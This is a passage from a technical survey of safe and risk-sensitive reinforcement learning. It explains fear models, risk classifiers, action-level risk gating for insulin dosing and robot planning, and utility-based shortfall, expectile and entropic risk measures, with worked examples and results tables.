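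The four tasks were parking a car, balancing a pole, keeping a simulated helicopter hovering, and managing the company described earlier. The accidents to avoid were car crashes, a fallen pole, helicopter crashes and bankruptcy. The size of the random changes determines how much risk the agent takes. Without them, it stays within its safe routine and learns nothing new. Nobody knows the best way to explore any of these tasks, so García and Fernández could not measure how far their agent fell short of it.

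### The last steps before a catastrophe

Other methods label the steps just before past accidents. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used this approach to address a weakness in deep Q-networks, which estimate the Q-function with a neural network and train it on stored transitions. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The network then stops assigning them low values, and the agent drifts back towards them. A large negative reward does not solve the problem, because the penalised transitions drop out too.

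Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which has its own memory. When a run ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the run into a safe buffer. With a "fear radius" $k_r$ of 20, a run that crashes after 200 steps adds 20 dangerous states and 180 safe ones. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep every entry. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers and gives each state a score $F(s)$ between 0 and 1. The Q-network then learns towards the target

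$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With a reward of 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a best next value of 10, the usual target is 10. At $\lambda=5$, a fear score of 0.8 lowers it to 6, while a score of 0.02 leaves it at 9.9.

Lipton and colleagues interpret $F$ as the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k_r$ steps, but equal sampling inflates the estimate. If only one state in a hundred belongs in the danger buffer, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent. When $F$ is used as a penalty, a smaller $\lambda$ can partly offset this. A designer who instead banned all states with a score above 0.5 would ban many where the probability of catastrophe is only 1 or 2 percent.

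A fear penalty could also make the agent too cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$ if an optimal policy visits danger states with probability at most $\epsilon$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the loss is at most 0.01. This result assumes a perfect fear model, but a second theorem shows that the loss from an imperfect one shrinks with more data. Neither result helps much if the best route runs close to danger. A delivery robot whose only road follows a cliff is nearly always in a danger state, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the guarantee allows a loss of almost $\lambda$.

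The ordinary network kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it was learning on Adventure Seeker, a toy problem with one position variable and two actions. Something similar happened when it had to balance a pole on a cart. With the fear model, the agent learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely on both tasks. On Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in Seaquest, raised the score and reduced lost lives in Asteroids, and brought the largest improvement in Freeway. A higher score alone is weak evidence of safety, because the penalty also tends to speed up learning.

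The labels depend on how the agent behaved. By Lipton and colleagues' definition, a state one step from a cliff edge is a danger state, because a catastrophe is within reach. But if the agent passes through that state safely a thousand times and falls once, nearly all the entries for the state end up in the safe buffer. The method also needs catastrophes to learn from. Lipton and colleagues mainly want to stop an agent from repeating its mistakes, since they doubt anyone can prevent every mistake without extensive prior knowledge.

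A fixed radius treats the twentieth step before a crash like the last one, and the twenty-first as perfectly safe. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use graded labels instead. If a run ends at step $T$, the danger of the state at step $t$ is

$$D(s_t)=\gamma^{\,T-t}$$

for the last $H_r$ steps and 0 before that. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $H_r=10$, the label is 1 at the end, 0.59 five steps earlier and 0.35 ten steps earlier.

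Their agent predicts the next state for each possible action and takes the action that leads to the least danger. It needs no model of the reward, because it assumes that surviving longer always earns more reward. They tested it only on balancing a pole on a cart, where this assumption holds, and it learned in fewer steps than several standard algorithms. The assumption can fail in a task where the agent also has to get somewhere, because the safest action may be to stay put.

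### Asking people about imagined steps

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have a person label transitions that have never happened. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded runs how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imagined runs, and the person labels every transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST trains several neural networks to predict these labels, then generates new runs, collects more labels and retrains the networks until the person is satisfied with the predictions.

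Random imagined runs would rarely be informative, so ReQueST searches for four kinds: runs on which the networks disagree most, runs that differ from those already labelled, runs with the highest predicted reward, and runs with the lowest. In the high-reward runs, the person may spot behaviour that the networks wrongly score highly, while the low-reward runs supply examples of unsafe steps. A further term in the search favours realistic runs. If its weight is too low, the person may not understand the runs, and if it is too high, the search finds only ordinary behaviour.

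The predicted reward of a transition is an average over the three marks:

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_c p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

Suppose a good transition is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks assign these labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the predicted reward is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The agent will tend to avoid the transition, although it is five times as likely to be good as unsafe.

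ReQueST labels only the unsafe transition and relies on planning to identify the steps that lead to it. Before each action, the agent simulates several steps ahead and adds up their predicted rewards. A harmless-looking step therefore scores badly if every simulated continuation includes an unsafe transition. Planning can't detect an accident beyond the last simulated step.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the trained networks recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues used for comparison learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. However, programs did the judging in place of people, so the results do not show how well people can judge imagined steps.

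Reddy and colleagues trained the model of the environment on runs with random actions, which in a real plant could cause the accidents that the imagined runs are meant to avoid. They suggest using safe demonstrations by an expert instead, but the model would then have to predict what happens in unsafe states without any examples of them.

### Comparing bad runs with all runs

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, do without a fixed look-back. They take every pair of a state and an action from a run that ended in an unsafe state, including the first pair of the run. Finding examples of the opposite is harder, since nobody can be sure that a pair never leads to an unsafe state. Zhang and Guo therefore train a classifier $F$ to tell pairs from bad runs apart from pairs drawn from all runs, good and bad. The probability that a pair leads to an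 unsafe state is then

$$p=\frac{F}{1-F}$$

Suppose one run in ten ends badly, and every run starts with the same pair. This pair doesn't help predict how a run will end, so its risk should be 0.1. The ideal classifier gives it a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.091, which the formula converts to a risk of 0.1. A pair that occurs only in bad runs gets a score of 0.5 and a risk of 1. Zhang and Guo limit $F$ to the range from 0 to 0.5 because a higher score would mean a probability above 1.

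The data can thus show how long before an accident the danger begins. But the probability depends on the behaviour that produced the runs. If the agent was clumsy when it collected most of its data and has since become more skilful, the classifier will overstate the current danger.

A pair lies in the unsafe region if $p>\eta$, where $\eta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. The agent ends a training run when it is about to enter this region. Zhang and Guo estimate how soon this happens in a run that would otherwise reach an unsafe state after $H$ steps:

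$$T=\left\lfloor\frac{\eta-p_0}{1-p_0}\,H\right\rfloor$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk at the start, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $p_0=0.1$, $\eta=0.55$ and $H=100$, the fraction is 0.45/0.9, so the agent stops after 50 steps.

The formula raises the risk from $p_0$ to 1 by the same amount at every step, which is 0.009 in this example. Real danger often builds less evenly. If the risk stayed at 0.1 for 97 steps and then climbed to 1 over the last three, the same threshold would stop the run only one or two steps before the accident, perhaps too late for the agent to prevent it.

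Zhang and Guo also use the predicted risk during learning by subtracting $\lambda p$ from every reward. They derive a weight $\lambda$ large enough to make every bad run worse than every safe run of the same length:

$$\lambda>\frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{max}-r_{min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma^{H-T})}$$

For rewards that differ by at most 1, with $p_0=0.1$, $H=100$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the two formulas give:

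| Threshold η | Steps before the run stops | Steps left before the accident | Minimum weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 10 | 90 | 6.2 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 0.91 | 90 | 10 | 18.0 |

A high threshold allows longer runs, and so more exploration, but leaves less time to avoid the accident. It also requires a heavier penalty, because the derivation counts the penalty only after the run has entered the unsafe region. The discount factor has an even larger effect. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.55$, the minimum weight rises from 4.8 to about 355, because a penalty that starts 50 steps ahead is discounted to half a percent of its full value.

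Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots. It performed about as well as a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and much better than other methods without one. They accept that the agent will inevitably enter unsafe states at first, before the classifier has anything to learn from.

### Scoring each candidate action

A fear model scores states rather than the actions a controller has to choose between. At the same blood sugar reading, a small dose of insulin may be safe and a large one dangerous. Two methods from 2026 give each candidate action its own risk score before the controller acts.

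#### Insulin doses with incomplete information

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. An insulin pump, for example, receives a glucose reading but has no measurement of how much of the last meal the body has yet to absorb. The usual approach tracks the probability of every possible hidden state, which is slow. Liu and colleagues instead summarise the last eight readings and doses, a period of 24 minutes, and predict the near-term risk $\hat\rho$ of a safety violation for each possible dose.

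This prediction affects the choice in two ways. The controller first excludes all doses with a risk above 0.25. It then compares the remaining doses by a mixture of two estimates of their value, the highest and the lowest given by five neural networks:

$$Q^{gate}=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^{+}+\hat\rho\,Q^{-}$$

If a dose has estimates of 10 and 4, its score is 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.8 at a risk of 0.2. At a risk of 0.3, the controller excludes it because the risk is over the limit. If every dose is over the limit, the controller chooses the one with the lowest risk.

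Liu and colleagues tested the method for 14 days on ten simulated patients in each age group. The table gives the average percentage of time that patients spent in the target range and below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low blood sugar. PID is a conventional feedback controller, and the planner is the slow approach that tracks hidden states.

| Controller | Adults, in range | Adults, too low | Adolescents, in range | Adolescents, too low |
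|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 65.7 | 13.8 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 66.6 | 20.3 |
| Planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 56.9 | 10.0 |

Risk gating kept patients in range longest and needed about a tenth of the planner's computing time. But adults spent almost twice as much time with low blood sugar as they did under PPO, which has no risk predictor. The differences are also small compared with the variation between patients, since adults' time in range had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also added fixed rules that withhold insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling, so the results are not due to the predictor alone.

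The controller's prediction of whether the risk was above 0.25 agreed with a later calculation in 98 percent of steps. The later calculation used the same risk formula, but with the actual next glucose response in place of the predicted one. The agreement shows that the controller predicts the next response well, which is easier than predicting whether a patient will have low blood sugar later. Both calculations put the risk above the threshold in nearly half of all steps. Raising the threshold let the controller choose riskier doses and could substantially increase the time patients spent with low blood sugar.

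The method also worked in two simulated navigation tasks, in which the agent must earn reward while avoiding safety costs. In the first, it reduced the average cost from 110 under PPO to 37, but the reward also fell, from 11.4 to 5.4. Other algorithms had even lower costs but earned almost no reward. In the second task, the cost fell from 278 to 106 and the reward from 25 to 11.

#### Plans inside a frozen world model

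Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, score whole plans for robots that receive only camera images. One pre-trained network turns images of the present situation and the goal into a plan, and a second, the world model, predicts where the plan would lead. Deng and colleagues leave both networks unchanged and add a small network that estimates the risk of each five-step block in the predicted future. This network's training labels come from a simulator, which records whether a block contains a violation such as entering a forbidden zone.

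If every block is below a set threshold, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, the controller tries 385 alternatives and chooses the one closest to the original plan among those that pass the same test. If none passes, the robot stops or takes one of the least risky alternatives. In 1,968 pairs of runs, this produced the same actions as searching at every decision, with 18 to 70 percent less computing time.

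Choosing the closest safe plan by squared distance left many robots stuck. For a robot heading straight for a wall at speed 1, the smallest safe change is to stop, which has a squared distance of 1, compared with 1.25 for moving along the wall at half speed. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for changes in speed, which raises the totals to 2 for stopping and 1.5 for moving along the wall. In a maze, this reduced unnecessary stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run and increased safe arrivals from 72 to 76 percent, but violations also rose from 7.6 to 9.1 percent.

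They tested the method on five tasks: moving between two rooms, reaching a position with a jointed arm, navigating unfamiliar mazes, moving a cube with a gripper, and pushing a T-shaped block. A safe arrival means the robot reached its goal without a violation. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Safe arrivals, original plans | Safe arrivals, risk-triggered search | Hazardous plans detected | Safe plans flagged |
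|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5 | 88.2 | 91.5 | 6.0 |
| Jointed arm | 8.5 | 50.2 | 94.9 | 2.5 |
| Maze | 50.0 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 11.1 |
| Cube | 97.5 | 97.9 | 78.8 | 9.4 |
| T-shaped block | 75.6 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 2.8 |

The original plans brought the arm to its goal in 81.5 percent of runs, but most of these runs crossed the forbidden zone. Even with risk-triggered search, 38 percent of the arm's runs contained a violation. A recovery controller that Deng and colleagues adapted for comparison did slightly better on the arm, with 50.5 percent safe arrivals and 22 percent violations. The search made almost no difference for the cube and the T-shaped block. The two detection figures for the T-shaped block come from an offline test that used a different threshold than the robot used, so they do not explain the robot's performance.

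Another experiment shows why it matters to score actions rather than states. Deng and colleagues measured how often a risk score ranked a hazardous plan above a safe one that started from the same image. A score based only on the image gives both plans the same risk, so its accuracy is 50 percent, the level of chance. Adding the proposed actions raised the accuracy to 55 percent for the two rooms and 53 percent for the arm. With the predicted future, it reached 79 percent in both tasks.

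### How far back a label should reach

If a label covers the last $k$ steps before an accident, the model learns to predict whether an accident will follow within $k$ steps, so $k$ determines how early the warning can come.

Suppose an agent has an accident every 1,000 steps. The five steps before it are decisive, in the sense that they occur only on the way to an accident, while all other steps look alike whatever follows. An ideal classifier that trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, as in intrinsic fear, gives these scores:

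| Look-back | Ordinary step | Decisive step, five before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 1 |

With a look-back of 2, the first three decisive steps are labelled safe, and the classifier misses them. With a look-back of 50, ordinary steps make up 45 of the 50 dangerous examples, or 90 percent, and all of the safe ones, so an ordinary step scores 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. A threshold of 0.4 would then raise an alarm at every step. Training on the steps in their natural proportions would lower the score of an ordinary step to about 0.05. Moazami and Doerschuk's graded labels also help, since at $\gamma=0.9$ a step 50 before the accident has a label of only 0.005.

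The look-back also has to include steps before the point of no return. In the turbine run, a look-back of eight steps or fewer would label only states from which the accident can no longer be avoided. A controller that uses the score to block actions would then intervene when no action could help. A short look-back is less of a problem for a penalty in the learning target, because Q-learning passes low values back from each state to the ones before it. The agent can then learn to avoid the earlier steps as well, though discounting weakens the effect with distance.

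Long windows can also fail because they include steps after the goal is reached. In one of Deng and colleagues' cube runs, the original plan would have reached the goal safely in four steps, but the risk check covered 25. The cube would have drifted out of bounds during the unused steps, so the controller rejected the plan, and the robot was still short of its goal after 50 steps.

For the T-shaped block, Deng and colleagues found hardly any difference between a window of 5 steps and one of 15. They did 384 runs with each, and the robot arrived safely in 82.8 percent of runs in both cases. With the longer window, one fewer run had a violation, and in one more run the robot stayed safe but ran out of time.

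The alarm threshold mattered much more. Deng and colleagues trained a predictor that ranked plans for this task very well. With a threshold that rejected none of 242 safe plans, it detected only 3.5 percent of the hazardous ones. A lower threshold detected 96.5 percent but rejected 17 of the safe plans, and the search found no acceptable alternative 139 times. Using the lower threshold prevented violations in six runs, but the overall rate of safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points because too many other runs no longer reached their goal.

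False alarms caused a similar problem in the maze. When Deng and colleagues allowed the controller to search at no more than half of its decisions, safe arrivals rose from 75.8 to 83.9 percent because fewer robots ran out of time on detours. Violations also rose, from 9.1 to 15.9 percent, so the limit is an improvement only if hitting a wall is not much worse than running out of time.

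## Utility-based shortfall in the learning update, from 2013

A controller with a separate risk predictor estimates both the value and the risk of each action, and the designer has to decide how to trade one against the other. Another approach keeps only the value estimate and makes it cautious. The agent compares each outcome with its current estimate and gives more weight to outcomes below the estimate than to those above it.

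### A sure amount in place of a threshold

The measure behind this approach comes from finance. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, extended the work of Artzner and colleagues on coherent measures to a wider class, the convex measures, and used a bound on shortfall risk as their case study. In the sign convention used here, one chooses an increasing utility function $u$ and an acceptance level $x_0$, and looks for the largest sure amount $m$ that satisfies

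$$E[u(X-m)]\ge x_0$$

This amount is the utility-based shortfall of $X$. Despite the name, a higher value is better.

The name makes more sense with a utility function that ignores gains, $u(x)=\min(0,x)$. With $x_0=-0.5$, the condition limits the mean shortfall below $m$ to 0.5. The designer chooses this limit, and the formula gives the threshold $m$. For a gamble that yields 12 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise (action A in the earlier comparison), 0.1 × (20 + m) = 0.5, so $m=-15$.

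Reinforcement learning uses utility functions that also count gains. Suppose that $x_0=0$, that gains relative to $m$ count once and that losses relative to $m$ count three times. If $u$ is continuous and strictly increasing, the condition holds with equality at the largest $m$, so for the same gamble

$$0.9\,(12-m)+3\times 0.1\,(-20-m)=0$$

The solution is $m=4$, compared with a mean of 8.8. A win is 8 above $m$ and a loss is 24 below it, so the weighted gains (0.9 × 8 = 7.2) equal the weighted losses (0.3 × 24 = 7.2).

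One can also read the result as an ordinary mean with a distorted probability. If the loss had a probability of 25 percent, the mean would be 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 20 = 4. The table shows how both figures change with the weight on losses.

| Weight on losses | Value m | Probability of loss that would give this mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 10% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 9 | −4.0 | 50% |
| 100 | −17.4 | 92% |
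| 1,000 | −19.7 | 99% |

A weight of 1 gives the mean, and as the weight grows, the value approaches the worst case, −20.

Counting losses three times relative to a fixed threshold of 0 would give a similar score, 10.8 − 6 = 4.8. The two scores change by different amounts when the zero point of the reward moves. If every outcome rises by 30, the gamble pays 42 or 10. No outcome is then below 0, so the fixed-threshold score is just the mean, 38.8. The utility-based shortfall rises by exactly 30, to 34, and still reflects the danger of the worse outcome.

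### Weighting the surprise

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, put this measure into Q-learning. After each transition, ordinary Q-learning calculates the temporal difference error, or surprise: the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. It then moves the estimate by a fraction of the surprise. The new algorithm passes the surprise through the utility function first:

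$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[u\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)-x_0\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the agent's estimate for the gamble is 4, the run ends after one step and $\eta=0.01$. A win raises the estimate by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, and a loss lowers it by 0.01 × 3 × 24 = 0.72. Wins are nine times as common as losses, so the changes cancel on average and the estimate stays near 4, even though the update doesn't use the probabilities.

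In a 2002 paper with the same title, Mihatsch and Neuneier had already transformed the surprise this way, weighting good surprises by $1-\kappa$ and bad ones by $1+\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.5$ the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, again a three-to-one ratio. Shen and colleagues showed that this rule is one case of the utility-based shortfall and proved convergence for a family of utility functions.

The proof requires the slope of $u$ to stay between two positive constants. If the slope were zero somewhere, the agent would ignore some surprises, and if it were unlimited, a single surprise could move the estimate arbitrarily far. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, as in ordinary Q-learning. An exponential utility function violates the slope condition, so Shen and colleagues cut it off at large values.

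The utility function can curve differently for gains and losses. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2014) point out in *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes* that it does not have to be convex or concave, so the same agent can be cautious about some surprises and seek risk in others.

A weight of three is just enough to change the can-collecting robot's decision on a low charge, where recharging scores 10.75, searching 10.69 and waiting 10.67. The robot therefore searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one, which is the careful policy from the first section. The agent that maximised the expected return searched on a low charge, and Heger's worst-case agent waited forever.

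The weight applies to each step, though, not to the return of a whole run. Suppose the agent plays the gamble twice without discounting. Applying the measure at each step gives 4 + 4 = 8. Applying it to the total, which is 24, −8 or −40, gives about 10.1, because wins can offset losses. Over a hundred plays, the two values are 400 and roughly 840, and the mean total is 880. An agent that learns from the step-by-step values is as cautious about a long series of small independent gambles as about a single one, even though the series is relatively safe.

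In the conference talk *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, Delage (2025) describes this as a general trade-off. A measure of the total return is easy to interpret, but a plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. A measure applied step by step avoids this inconsistency and has a Bellman equation, but its value can be hard to interpret. For example, a value of 400 for the hundred gambles is neither a likely result nor a bound on bad results.

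### Bad compared with what

The surprise can also serve as a graded risk label for a transition. The reference point is the agent's own estimate for that state and action, so the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold $\tau$.

The surprise is useful when the reward looks harmless. With a weight of three, the robot's value is 11.9 on a high charge and 10.7 on a low one. A search from a high charge always earns 2. If the charge stays high, the surprise is 2 + 0.9 × 11.9 − 11.9, or about +0.8. If the charge drops to low, it is about −0.3. No threshold on the reward could separate these two transitions, but the surprise is negative only for the one that brings the robot closer to a flat battery. The surprise also depends on the situation. A reward of 1 may be normal for a turbine at low load but a sign of trouble at full load, where the agent has learned to expect 3.

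The same feature can hide danger that the agent has learned to expect. Suppose the gamble's probabilities are reversed, so that it loses 20 nine times out of ten. With a weight of three, its value is −18.9, so a loss is only 1.1 below the estimate, compared with 24 below when losses were rare. An alarm triggered by surprises below −10 would catch the rare loss but miss the routine one. If an action always loses 20, the surprise shrinks to zero as the agent learns this.

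The estimate still reflects the danger, and an agent with a better alternative will avoid an action it values at −18.9. The problem arises when someone uses the surprise alone as the label, or when every available action is about equally bad. A fixed threshold on the reward marks all these losses, however often they occur. Neither label detects harm that the reward doesn't include, such as the overflow in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank.

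Surprise also doesn't distinguish danger from inaccurate estimates. If an agent's estimates start too high, almost every action will at first return less than estimated, including safe ones. Labels taken from early training therefore mainly show where the estimates were wrong.

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the mismatch between estimates and new evidence into an explicit risk score for actions. In each state, they convert the agent's current Q-values into a set of shares that add up to 1, one share per action, and do the same for the target values towards which the agent is learning. They then compute the cheapest way to turn the first set into the second. An action's risk $U(s,a)$ is the net share that has to move into or out of it, divided by a measure of the total mismatch. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

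$$Q(s,a)-\beta\,U(s,a)$$

In their example, one action has a Q-value of 0.4 and a risk of 0.62, and another has a Q-value of 0.3 and a risk of 0.37. At $\beta=0.5$ the scores are about 0.09 and 0.11, so the agent chooses the second action, which is more predictable but has a lower Q-value. They report fewer visits to risky states without a loss of performance in a grid world with uncertain rewards, a cliff walk with traps and a rover task with partly hidden obstacles.

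This score rates an action as risky if the agent's estimate of its value keeps changing, even upwards, because the formula takes the absolute difference. Shahrooei and Baheri prove that a large enough $\beta$ reduces visits to hazardous states, but their argument relies on these states repeatedly causing corrections to the estimates. A hazard with the same outcome every time stops causing corrections once the agent has learned that outcome.

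### Thirty people and a stock market

Shen and colleagues developed their algorithm partly to describe how people learn. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of human choice, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that they tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

A utility function applied to the surprise can reproduce this distortion without a separate formula for probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a choice yields 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the utility function is $0.5x^2$ for good surprises and $-x^2$ for bad ones. Solving for the value as before shows that the agent treats a 10 percent chance of the better outcome as if it were 19 percent, and a 90 percent chance as if it were 68 percent.

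Thirty healthy young adults played stockbrokers in a test of the model. In each round, a participant made three decisions in a row, investing 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros each time. The amount also determined which of seven market situations came next. Always investing 2 or 3 euros earned an average of 90 per round, while always investing 0 or 1 lost an average of 9.75. Results varied less with the smaller investments, with a standard deviation of 6.9 against 14.9, so participants who avoided variation in this game lost money.

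Each of the 30 participants played 80 rounds. During the last 60 rounds, 17 people mostly followed the most profitable path, six mostly followed the one that lost money, and seven had no clear preference. Ordinary Q-learning would predict that people find the most profitable path, so it does not explain the choices of the other 13.

Shen and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices: ordinary Q-learning, their own algorithm, which applies the utility function to the surprise, and a model that applies it to the reward instead. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which falls as fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, their own algorithm scored −500 and the model that transformed the reward scored −23, although it had one more parameter. Both models used the same kind of curve, so the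 improvement in fit came mostly from comparing the reward with an expectation.

The participants also lay in a brain scanner. The surprises from the fitted model correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had linked to learning from reward. The model's Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the insula, whereas the Q-values from ordinary Q-learning predicted no changes in activity, even at a lenient statistical threshold. This supports the idea that people's expectations already include a judgement of risk, but other models might produce similar sequences of values, so it does not show that the brain carries out this particular update.

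A function that describes people well is not necessarily a good rule for a machine. Most participants were risk-averse about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, so a loss four times as large counted less than four times as much. With an exponent of 0.5, it would count only twice as much. An industrial controller that copied this would treat a large failure as little worse than a moderate one. The straight-line function with a weight of three avoids this, since a loss four times as large counts four times as much.

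### Measures an agent can learn by regression

The update works because of a property called elicitability. Delage calls a risk measure elicitable if it is the unique value that minimises the average of some scoring function. The mean, for example, is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error.

The utility-based shortfall with a weight of three minimises a squared error in which outcomes below the estimate count three times. For the gamble, with an estimate of $y$, the average score is

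$$0.9\,(12-y)^2+0.3\,(-20-y)^2$$

This is 258 at the mean, $y=8.8$, and 250 at $y=0$, with a minimum of 230.4 at $y=4$. The slope of each term is proportional to the weighted surprise, so moving the estimate by a fraction of that surprise is a small step downhill on this score. The agent can take this step after observing a single transition. Without a scoring function, it would generally have to estimate the distribution of outcomes first and then compute the risk from it.

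Statisticians call the value that minimises this weighted squared error an expectile. Delage cites a result by Bellini and Bignozzi that the expectiles from the mean to the worst case are the only coherent risk measures that are elicitable, meaning that each is the unique minimiser of some expected score. CVaR is coherent but not an expectile, so it is not elicitable, and an agent cannot learn it with the same simple update. Value at risk is elicitable but not coherent.

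Because the method amounts to regression, it also works with neural networks. In work on hedging financial options, Marzban, Delage and Li replaced the squared error in a standard deep learning algorithm with the expectile's score and left the rest largely unchanged.

### Long-run averages

Discounting makes little sense for a machine that should run well for years, so engineers often maximise the average reward per step instead. Wang and Delage (2025) developed two forms of Q-learning for this case in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. Both algorithms subtract a reference value, such as the average of all current Q-values, at each update to stop the estimates from growing as costs accumulate.

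Wang and Delage's first algorithm takes the same action repeatedly from the same state and computes the risk from the sample, without using elicitability. A small sample gives a biased answer. With one play of the gamble, the computed risk is the outcome itself, which averages 8.8 instead of the correct 4. Wang and Delage remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. The algorithm draws a random number $N$, takes the action $2^{N+1}$ times, and compares the risk computed from the whole sample with the risk computed from each half. The differences show how the bias shrinks as samples grow, and with suitable weights they cancel it on average.

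Wang and Delage prove that this algorithm converges to the best policy for several families of risk measures, including utility-based shortfall with bounded slopes and mixtures of the mean and CVaR, but not CVaR alone. For these families, the proof requires that some state be reachable in one step from every state under every action, and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other under every policy. A plant that can suffer permanent damage violates the second condition, because no policy can return it to an undamaged state. The theorem also requires an infinite expected number of samples per update, although the algorithm worked in experiments with an average of six.

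The second algorithm passes the surprise through a loss function, as Shen and colleagues did, and needs only one transition per update. It can therefore learn from recorded data, while the first needs a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly. But nobody has yet proved that the second converges in average-cost problems.

Both algorithms approached the correct value on a random problem with ten states and five actions, where bad surprises were weighted three times as heavily as good ones. With the same number of samples, the algorithm without a proof converged faster and varied less between runs.

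Wang and Delage also computed policies for three standard problems: replacing a machine, managing a reservoir and controlling an inventory. They used a planning algorithm that was given the probabilities, so the results show what the objective can achieve, not how well an agent learns such policies. The table gives the average risk when bad surprises count nine times as much as good ones.

| Problem | Policy that minimises average cost | Policy that minimises this risk | Reduction |
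|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 69.94 | 68.75 | 1.7% |
| Reservoir | 20.64 | 20.25 | 1.9% |
| Inventory | 28.19 | 24.87 | 11.8% |

Only the inventory problem offered much room for improvement. In the other two problems, an agent that ignored risk did almost as well as the risk-averse agent, even when both were measured by the risk-averse agent's criterion.

### Entropic risk

An exponential utility function gives another well-known special case, the entropic risk measure:

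$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. For small $\beta$ the measure is roughly the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst case. The gamble is worth 8.3 at $\beta=0.01$, 5.3 at 0.05, −0.1 at 0.1 and −17.7 at 1. Unlike the weights of an expectile, $\beta$ has to be adjusted when the unit of the reward changes. A designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100 to keep the same preferences.

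Entropic risk has an advantage for long runs. Without discounting, applying it step by step gives the same result as applying it to the total, so the agent does not become more cautious merely because the task has many steps. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use this property for tasks that eventually end and have no discount factor. Entropic risk is also elicitable, which gives the update

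$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)-\eta\,\big(e^{-\beta z}-1\big)$$

where $z$ is the surprise. At $\beta=0.1$, the gamble's estimate settles at −0.1. A win is then a surprise of 12.1 and raises the estimate by 0.70η, while a loss is a surprise of −19.9 and lowers it by 6.3η. With nine wins to each loss, these changes cancel. No good surprise can ever raise the estimate by more than η, however large it is, but the effect of a bad surprise grows exponentially.

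This growth can drive the value to minus infinity. Suppose each step costs 1 and the run then ends with probability 0.1. The average run has ten steps, so the mean return is −10. At $\beta=0.1$ the entropic risk is about −30. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.105, the exponential penalty on long runs grows faster than their probability falls, and the risk is minus infinity. Su and colleagues therefore set bounds on the surprise in advance. If a surprise falls outside them, the algorithm treats $\beta$ as too large and sets the value to minus infinity. They prove convergence assuming that all surprises stay within the bounds. Bounds that are too narrow can make the algorithm miss a good solution, while wide bounds make it slower to detect that no finite value exists.

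They also use the algorithm to optimise entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that replaces $\beta$ with a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

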